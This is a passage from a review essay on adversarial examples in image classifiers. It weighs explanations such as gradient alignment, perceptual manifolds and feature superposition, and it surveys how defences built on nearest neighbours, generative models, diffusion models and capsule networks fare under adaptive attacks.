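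Some of the protection extended beyond the budgets in the table. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the $L_2$ budget to 1, the network aligned to a diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for $L_2$ adversarial training. It also did better on five of seven other kinds of attack. This is some evidence against the prediction that networks trained by gradient descent have little resistance to changes not covered in training. However, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, its accuracy was 1.9%.

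It is less clear whether the gradients help because they look meaningful. A direction towards one arbitrary picture of a horse poorly describes how to make a given cat look more like a horse, and Ganz and colleagues note that such targets look like ghostly overlays of two images. Yet this target worked about as well as the class average and better than the nearest neighbour. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the network any broad, consistent direction. However, the diffusion targets added a good deal more, and networks trained with a larger $\lambda$ had higher robust accuracy and gradients that looked more meaningful.

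Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a related idea on full-size ImageNet pictures. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, to align its class gradients with a map of the edges in each picture. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.0%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. But a picture's edge map is the same whichever class the gradient is for, so aligning gradients with it can teach the network which parts of the picture to use but not what each class looks like.

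A plain penalty on the size of the gradient did better still, at 51.6%. The resulting gradients also followed edges as closely as those of the adversarially trained network, although the objective had no term for edges. One would expect this if, as Srinivas and colleagues argue, a penalty that treats all directions alike mostly removes the off-manifold part of the gradient.

With the penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLU units reached only 6.8% robust accuracy, but replacing the ReLUs with a smooth version raised this to 30.0%. Under adversarial training, the same replacement added only one percentage point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that a ReLU's slope changes abruptly, which makes a penalty on slopes hard to minimise by gradient descent. Whether a change of objective succeeds can therefore depend on the architecture, although the part responsible here was easy to replace.

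### Aligned gradients without robustness

A later defence shows that gradients can look meaningful even when a network is fragile. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, feeds a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers from several of its layers. Attacks on this network that start from a blank image, with no limit on how much they can change it, produce recognisable features of the target class. The defence also did well under AutoAttack, with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

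In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 10.9%. They found that the random noise and the rule for combining answers made the loss jagged at small scales, so its gradient no longer pointed towards nearby adversarial examples. Their attack replaced that rule with a simple average, averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise, and transferred the resulting pictures to the real defence. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because a bug had let the original attack exceed its budget. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) also describes a model that people can interpret but that isn't robust.

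This weakens the claim that aligned gradients imply robustness, since the usual visual check makes large changes to a picture and can miss directions in which a small change would fool the network. It doesn't directly refute Ganz and colleagues' numbers, because their networks use neither random noise nor an unusual combining rule, and AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't need gradients. But no published attack seems to have targeted those networks, and their reported robustness could fall if one did. The same caution applies to *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025), which aligns gradients with a network's internal features. *DeepDefense* reports beating adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.2% under APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, and by up to 24.7% under the one-step fast-gradient attack.

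### Recognisable features and the right concept

Most of the evidence that these gradients match human perception comes from researchers looking at pictures. Ganz and colleagues say that no quantitative measure of this match exists, and they judged it by eye. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that establishing alignment with human perception would require experiments on human subjects and a rigorous definition. The finding that pictures built to mislead robust networks also mislead people is stronger evidence.

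A network may rely on features that people recognise but that aren't part of the object, such as the savannah behind a zebra. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an $L_\infty$-robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, it appeared to rely on the background instead of the animal, so following its gradient didn't turn one animal into the other.

This seems to be a general tendency. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did. The effect was stronger for $L_2$ training than for $L_\infty$. Their explanation is that an attacker can concentrate the whole $L_2$ budget on the object if the model uses only the object, but has to spread it more thinly if the model also uses the background.

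This doesn't contradict the digit experiment of Srinivas and colleagues, where the added letter carried no information about the label. In real photographs, backgrounds often do predict the label, so even the Bayes-optimal classifier would use them. Robust training removes sensitivity to changes that look like noise, but it doesn't distinguish the remaining patterns that people consider part of the object from those they don't.

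### A small change of objective or a missing preference

These experiments are evidence that gradient descent on neural networks can find features that people recognise. The network designs and the optimiser stayed the same or nearly so. Changing the objective or adding noise to the pictures was enough to produce such features, without anyone describing what the objects look like. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from training a standard classifier design to model the pictures as well as their labels. The classifier could then generate images, and it also became more robust.

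But the same experiments support the complaint that standard training lacks a preference that people have to add. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret showed that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The gradients therefore depend on the learner's inductive bias, which the ordinary loss doesn't correct. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. To that extent, standard training does prefer the wrong functions, as critics of the paradigm claim.

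How serious this is depends on how much people have to add. For photographs they need to add little: a way of measuring distance between pictures, and a strength that is neither too low nor too high. The training data supply the rest. The fault therefore looks like a gap in the objective that people can fill. So far they have filled it only partly, since the gradient penalty still left robust accuracy on ImageNet 26 points below ordinary accuracy. Wei Dai's objection to adversarial training applies here too, because the remedy depends on knowing in advance that small changes in colour values don't matter.

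## Measurements of what networks represent

A gradient describes how a network responds to inputs close to one picture. Two recent accounts of adversarial examples are broader. One is based on measurements of the whole set of inputs a network assigns to a class, and the other on how a layer stores many features in few dimensions.

### Everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class:

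$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values in a picture, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ for picture $x$, and $p_0$ is a threshold, usually 0.9. The set includes every arrangement of colour values that meets the threshold, even those that look like static.

To draw a sample, the researchers start from an image of pure random noise and change it step by step to raise the class probability. They keep every value within the legal range and stop as soon as the probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio:

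$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 9 and the rest have a variance of 1, it falls to 3.6, because a single direction now dominates.

They compared the result with the participation ratio of real photographs of the same classes:

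| Network | Colour values per picture | Photographs of one class | Perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |

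CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes. Any piece of text can serve as a class, and its manifold is the set of images whose similarity to that text is at least 0.6. The manifold for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. The high dimension is therefore not limited to models trained on class labels.

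Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially many images to a class that people would not put there. They call this exponential misalignment. The misalignment would also explain adversarial examples, because a set that nearly fills the space of images is close to every image, including images of other things.

### From dimension to distance

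They make the last step precise with a toy model in which the manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term is exact. Two random images differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each direction, and the ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ of the directions, so nothing there can close the gap. Each added dimension removes 1/6.

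The second term is less reliable. In a simulation with half-axes between 6 and 30, which give an $R_{\text{eff}}$ of about 19.3, the squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives about 11 at full dimension. They differ because the derivation replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of average radius, while a random point sticks out furthest along the short axes. The toy model also doesn't bring a class within an attacker's reach, because a change of 8/255 to every colour value has a squared length of 3, far less than 50.

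The main evidence comes from 18 trained CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and a random image had to move further to reach them. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs of other classes were slightly shorter but followed the same order, and ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

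Samples from the most robust networks were occasionally recognisable. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer samples looked like those animals, and their manifolds had participation ratios between 80 and 140. But a network can become much more robust without its manifolds shrinking much in dimension. Another network, with 43% robust accuracy, still had participation ratios of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs.

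Lower-dimensional manifolds also didn't necessarily vary in the same ways as photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the manifolds' main directions of variation overlapped with those of real photographs only slightly more than chance would predict.

### Problems with the inference

All of this evidence from trained networks is correlational. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional manifolds, so the results don't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

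The sampling method could produce much of the correlation by itself. A small change makes a standard network 90% confident that noise is a cat, so the finished samples are still mostly the noise they started from, and uniform noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which overwrite more of the noise and make the samples more alike. The participation ratio and the distance would then both partly measure how far an image must move before its classification changes, which is close to the definition of robustness.

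The confidence threshold is another problem. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about ordinary test pictures, but robust ones are typically only 60–70% confident about the pictures they get right. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes typical photographs from a robust network's manifold but includes them in a standard network's. CLIP gives typical photographs a score of about 0.3 against a simple matching caption, so a threshold of 0.6 excludes them from its manifold too.

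An earlier measurement that started from training images also found very high-dimensional class regions in a standard network, so the high dimension is not just an effect of starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image from outside the target class and changed it only within a random flat slice of the $D$-dimensional image space. They increased the dimension of the slice until they could reliably find an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. If a slice of dimension $d^*$ is just large enough, the class region has an effective dimension of about $D - d^*$. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this gave more than 3,000 dimensions for every class.

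But Fort and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend across networks. Wider networks, networks trained on more pictures, and networks that were more robust to noise and blur had higher-dimensional class regions. Training on random labels, which leaves a network unable to classify new pictures, lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues did not measure robustness to attacks, so the two sets of results can both be right. Still, a lower dimension can't be a general sign that a network processes pictures more as people do.

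The comparison with people is also uneven, because it defines the human set more narrowly than the machine's. The machine's set contains every input that the network would confidently call a cat. The equivalent human set would contain every image that a person would confidently call a cat, including drawings, cats in impossible colours and photographs covered in static, but Salvatore and colleagues use only natural photographs. If a researcher sampled human perception the way they sampled networks, starting from noise and stopping as soon as a viewer was sure of seeing a cat, the samples would be faint cats under heavy noise. Their participation ratio could be far above 10.

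Standard networks clearly differ from people, since the networks confidently assign static to a class and people do not. But the ratio of 3,060 to 10 doesn't measure the size of that difference.

A classifier can also be robust when its class regions are high-dimensional. For example, a simple linear classifier withstands large changes to Nakkiran's black and white squares, even though its "white" region contains about half of all possible images and extends in almost every direction. Random noise lies right beside that region, but the black squares are far from it. Geometry alone therefore doesn't establish that robustness on photographs requires low-dimensional manifolds, which is an empirical hypothesis. A direct test would be to train networks to have smaller manifolds, without using adversarial examples, and see whether they became robust.

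### Features that share directions

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores features. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, starts from the common assumption that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activations. The layer's state $h$ is then a sum of directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. A layer with 20 dimensions can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

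If each direction has length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs it stays small because few features are active at once, and the network can learn a negative offset that cancels what remains. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, so that their contributions add up. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, each contributes only 0.01, but together they add 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation relies on the same kind of sum, but over colour values rather than features. The sum over features can occur again at every layer.

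The idea that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They studied small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When the features are rarely active, such a network does best by storing more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. When attacks were limited to 10% of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues point out that the networks may stay vulnerable even with unlimited data, because superposition is the best solution to their task. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

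Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, to test whether superposition affects vulnerability and vice versa. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under Elhage and colleagues' attack. Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs under attack, but they argue that this should, if anything, make networks with rare features look less vulnerable.

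To test the reverse direction, they trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust than the standard ones and stored fewer features per dimension, with about half the average interference between features. Robustness also depended on the arrangement of the features as well as their number. The new networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, and standard networks became less vulnerable when their features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

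Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, traces the reduction in superposition to features that adversarial training discards. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were thirty times weaker. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while standard training kept all 100 at two of the levels. Elimadi identifies the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. But the experiment's design almost guarantees that adversarial training will drop them. The attack budget works out to about 1 and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can overwrite it completely. The toy network also only reconstructs its input, so its weak features, unlike non-robust features in photographs, don't help to predict a label.

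### Superposition in real networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of directions. More superposition should make this harder. They compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and the activations of the more robust networks were easier to rebuild with the same number of entries. Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, the PGD attack raised the average number from 126 to 351.

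Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust. They say they know of no reason other than reduced superposition why robust networks' activations should be easier to reconstruct. But adversarial training might make activations simpler or less varied, which would help an autoencoder reconstruct them regardless of how much the features overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that untested confounds limit what this evidence shows about interference.

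The survey also describes evidence that robust networks don't always represent fewer features. Bereska and colleagues estimated a network's effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread across an autoencoder's features. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was complex or the network was small, but increased it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity.

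Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to a direct test by controlling the width of a single layer. They began with an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most. The right answer can be recomputed after any attack, so there is no doubt about whether the label has changed. For a network that maps inputs to the layer through a matrix $W_e$ and scores class $k$ with direction $w_k$, the best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

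$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

PGD found almost the same attack, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When the layer had two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer. Separately trained networks arranged the classes differently when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. With strong correlations in the data, which forced the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred. Shared non-robust features and shared interference are compatible explanations, since in both the data determine what the networks have in common. Gorton and Lewis make a similar link to explain why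 networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial pictures, which they say contain mixtures of useful features.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes it didn't target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

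Widening the layer reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised ordinary accuracy from about 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures improved with width. The small gain under attack is also evidence that interference in the last layer was not the main cause of this network's vulnerability. Earlier layers may still have contained plenty of superposition, which Stevinson and colleagues describe as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

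### A defect of training or a price of capacity

If the manifold account is right, the fault lies with standard training and not necessarily with gradient descent on neural networks. Salvatore and colleagues stress that training can reduce a manifold's dimension, though it can't reduce the number of colour values. Adversarial training has already reduced the dimension by more than a factor of ten. CLIP's results suggest that switching to another ordinary objective won't be enough, since matching captions also gives a network no reward for how it handles anything outside its training pictures. The account doesn't establish whether stronger training could close the remaining gap between 250 and the figure for photographs, or how much of that gap would have to close.

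Superposition looks more like a tradeoff. It lets a small network behave like a larger one, but Gorton and Lewis say that if it is the primary cause of adversarial examples, making a network robust would mean giving up that advantage. On this view, robust networks are less accurate because they represent fewer features. A wider network could then become robust without losing as many features, because it has more dimensions in which to represent them.

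Greater width won't necessarily have that effect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that when superposition is strong, the loss it causes falls in inverse proportion to a model's width. But this is an average loss, and an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a layer stores $n$ features in random directions in $m$ dimensions. The squared overlap between two features is about $1/m$, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. An attacker with a fixed $L_2$ budget over the features can combine all the overlaps, which multiplies the effect on the target by about

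$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{n-1}{m}}$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 2.4. It stays about the same if a network ten times as wide also stores ten times as many features. The wider network would perform better on average but would still have this source of vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues expect something like this for language models, because text contains a long tail of useful concepts and larger models seem to represent more of them. Image classifiers may have fewer useful features to add, but standard training does not reward leaving the extra capacity unused. Crowding can also occur without limited width. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, while training a vision transformer with 384 dimensions, the representation shrank from about 29 effective dimensions to 6. Attacks again followed the pattern of interference, although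 the network had far more dimensions than classes. The crowding in this case came from a training setting that engineers can change.

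## Whether other learning methods escape the problem

If training neural networks by gradient descent is the wrong way to learn, another kind of learner should resist attacks better on the same task. Researchers have attacked many alternatives, some older than deep learning and others that give a network a different objective or internal design. Several looked robust until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

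### Methods older than deep learning

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked a deep network and four older kinds of classifier, all trained on the same handwritten digits:

- Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each digit and picks the digit with the highest sum.
- A linear support vector machine also uses flat boundaries, but places them to leave the widest possible margin between classes.
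- A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one pixel with a threshold.
- Nearest neighbours stores the training pictures and gives a new picture the label of the stored ones closest to it.

All of them were vulnerable. Where an attack's strength was adjustable, Papernot and colleagues raised it until the target misclassified nearly every altered digit. This took large changes, up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 for the fast gradient sign method. The changes that fooled the decision tree were much smaller. Summed over all pixels, they were about a tenth the size of those used on the other models.

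The attacks also transferred between models. The support vector machine misclassified 91.4% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree 87.4%. The deep network was the hardest to fool this way, misclassifying at most 38.3% of the digits altered to fool any one model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the data explanation would account for transfer even between such different classifiers.

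The type of learner still makes some difference. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran a wide range of attacks on models trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. At an $L_2$ budget of 1.5, nearest neighbours had 53% accuracy and an ordinary network had 8%. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the figures were 22% and 0%. Some of the altered digits that nearest neighbours misclassified looked like blends of two digits, so a person might have hesitated over them too.

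### Attacks designed for one defence

A model that resists standard attacks may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows exactly how the finished defence works and uses that knowledge against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack on it.

Few defences have survived adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that such attacks defeated ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and then seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more, even though the people who proposed those defences had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate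 adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different one.

A common reason for false confidence is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist near an input but the gradient doesn't lead to them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking even in models made entirely of differentiable parts.

The multi-resolution ensemble, which had meaningful-looking gradients but little robustness, illustrates how a claim of natural robustness gets tested. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) began with the idea that people see an object as a stream of shifting, partly blurred views, while a classifier gets one sharp picture. Their network therefore receives noisy copies of each image that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random shifts and colour changes.

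They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly represent the image as a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or third-highest score for each class instead of the average. An attacker then has to fool several layers at once.

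Without any adversarial training, their best version scored 71.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.7% and 42.7% at the time. If these numbers had held, changing how the network takes in images and combines its layers would have matched the results of years of work on adversarial training.

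Zhang and colleagues tested the publicly released version, a single model that was slightly weaker. They first applied a check in which they retrained the last layer so that every picture was sure to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to establish robustness. They then strengthened the attack in stages, measuring accuracy on 100 test pictures:

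| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built against a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Every technique in the table already existed. On each dataset, more than half of the robustness AutoAttack had measured disappeared once the attack accounted for CrossMax and the noise.

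*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the bug in the attackers' first report, which had put the defence's accuracy near zero. Each round of the attack limited the change relative to the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds.

Fort also reported a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. He added that some successful attacks might not deserve to count. He had shown a lecture audience two attacked pictures, one of a house and one of the sea. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the model that they were a road and a mountain. If this happened often, robust accuracy would understate how well the model matches people, but two pictures are too few to show how often it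 happens. Zhang and colleagues found that a person could interpret the changes in some of their altered pictures but not in others.

Even Fort's figure is less than half the original claim. It is still well above the 0% typical of undefended networks, so the new design may have helped, but far less than the first evaluation suggested.

### Classifiers that model the pictures

An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes, while a generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like and picks the class under which a new picture is most probable. Proponents hope that a picture of a dog with faint speckle added will still be very improbable as a picture of a cat.

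Schott and colleagues trained one small image generator for each digit. To classify a picture $x$, their model searches for the short code $z$ from which each generator $G_y$ best reproduces it, and gives class $y$ the score

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \Big[-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z) - x\|_2^2 - D(z)\Big]$$

where $D(z)$ penalises unusual codes and $\sigma$ sets how closely the reproduction must match. A small change to $x$ can only slightly alter its distance from any generated digit, so the scores can't jump. From this, Schott and colleagues derived a guarantee that an attacker needs an $L_2$ change of at least 0.69 on average, provided that the search finds the best code.

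The search also makes ordinary gradient attacks hard to run. The team therefore added attacks that need no gradients, and designed one for this model that moves a picture towards the best reproduction by a wrong class. The lowest accuracies they could reach were:

| Model | No attack | $L_\infty$ budget 0.3 | $L_2$ budget 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
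| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Generative classifier | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Generative classifier, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network, from Mądry and colleagues, had learned to resist only $L_\infty$ changes, and it did worse than an ordinary network when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. The generative classifier was not trained against any attack, but it was the most robust in two of the three columns. It was weak against $L_\infty$ changes unless the team rounded the pixel values, which works on digits but not on colour photographs. When the researchers started from noise and adjusted it to raise a class's probability, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks gave confident answers, but the generative classifier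 did not.

These are good results, but only for digits. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the generative classifier labelled just 54% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, used a stronger type of generative model and reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also rejected any picture to which the model assigned too low a probability. An attack that starts from a real picture of the wrong class and moves towards the target picture failed on every digit but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture, at an $L_2$ budget of only about 0.13. The model assigned low probability to blends of two digits, but it assigned higher probability to blends of two CIFAR-10 pictures than to real photographs, so the rejection rule didn't stop the attack.

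Fetaya and colleagues blame the training objective, which is to assign high probability to the training data. Knowing which of ten classes a picture belongs to can improve its log-probability by at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3, while the log-probability of the whole picture is in the thousands. Training therefore only weakly favors models that get the class right.

They also proved that a generative model can be almost perfect on average and still be easy to fool. In their example, nearly all the data from one class lie in a thin shell around a ball. Since so few examples fall inside the ball, the model can be badly wrong there with little effect on its average score, yet an attacker can move an example from the shell into the ball with a small change. This score differs from the error rate that ordinary classifiers minimise, but both can be good on average while the model makes large errors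 on rare inputs that are close to common ones.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models renewed the hope. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to the test picture and measure how accurately the model predicts that noise when told to assume each class in turn. The class with the smallest error wins:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\|_2^2\big]\Big)$$

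Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ the picture at noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction and $w_t$ a weight.

"Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model" reports that an optimal diffusion model would have 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, but it defines "optimal" over a set of pictures that includes the test set. Such a model in effect compares each altered picture with stored examples that include the unaltered original, so the result is weak evidence of what a model could learn from training pictures alone. The trained diffusion model scored 35.9%, while earlier generative classifiers scored between 0% and 8.2% in the same comparison.

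First adjusting the picture, by at most 8/255, to make it more probable raised the score to 75.7%, compared with 70.9% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. The diffusion classifier's advantage was much larger against an attack that slightly bends the picture instead of changing its colours. It kept 89.5% accuracy, while four adversarially trained networks kept about 3% to 5%. None of these models had been trained against that attack. If the result is right, it is evidence against the prediction that gradient descent gives little protection beyond the changes covered in training.

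However, Chen and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defence and used only 512 test pictures. The full method adjusts each picture in five steps, but they had enough memory to compute exact gradients for only one step, so they attacked the five-step version with an approximation. The exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same result for one step, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the approximation is accurate for five. The bending attack also didn't reduce the plain version's accuracy at all, which can mean that an attack isn't working properly. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, say that diffusion-based defences need so much computation that full evaluation under strong attacks is difficult.

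DiffPure, a related method, uses a diffusion model to clean a picture before an ordinary network classifies it. Its designers reported 71.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, and Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.5% by attacking with better gradients. According to *TARO* (2026), a recent attack, DiffBreak, reduced the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes that a measure of visual similarity rates as small, so this figure isn't comparable with those at 8/255. *TARO* also proposes a new cleaning method and reports that it holds up substantially better, but in a test on only 64 pictures.

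A proof of robustness doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks are. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved that a diffusion classifier never trained on attacks correctly labels more than 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures under any $L_2$ change below 0.5. That limit is small, though, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.7.

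*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that classifiers built on a diffusion model's internal features achieve good robustness without adversarial training. This conflicts with the poor results Li and colleagues got from changing only the objective. But according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the models that compete on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. That paper uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training instead of replacing it.

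### Capsules and simulated visual cortex

Other researchers kept the objective of predicting labels and redesigned the network. A capsule network groups its units into capsules, each meant to represent a part of an object and properties such as its position and angle. The capsules for the parts make predictions about the whole object, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree.

On CIFAR-10, a capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy under the PGD attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. But its accuracy fell to 4.8% when PGD targeted the capsules' votes, according to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022). In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Michels, Uelwer and colleagues tried four attacks on several datasets and found capsule networks as easy to fool as ordinary ones.

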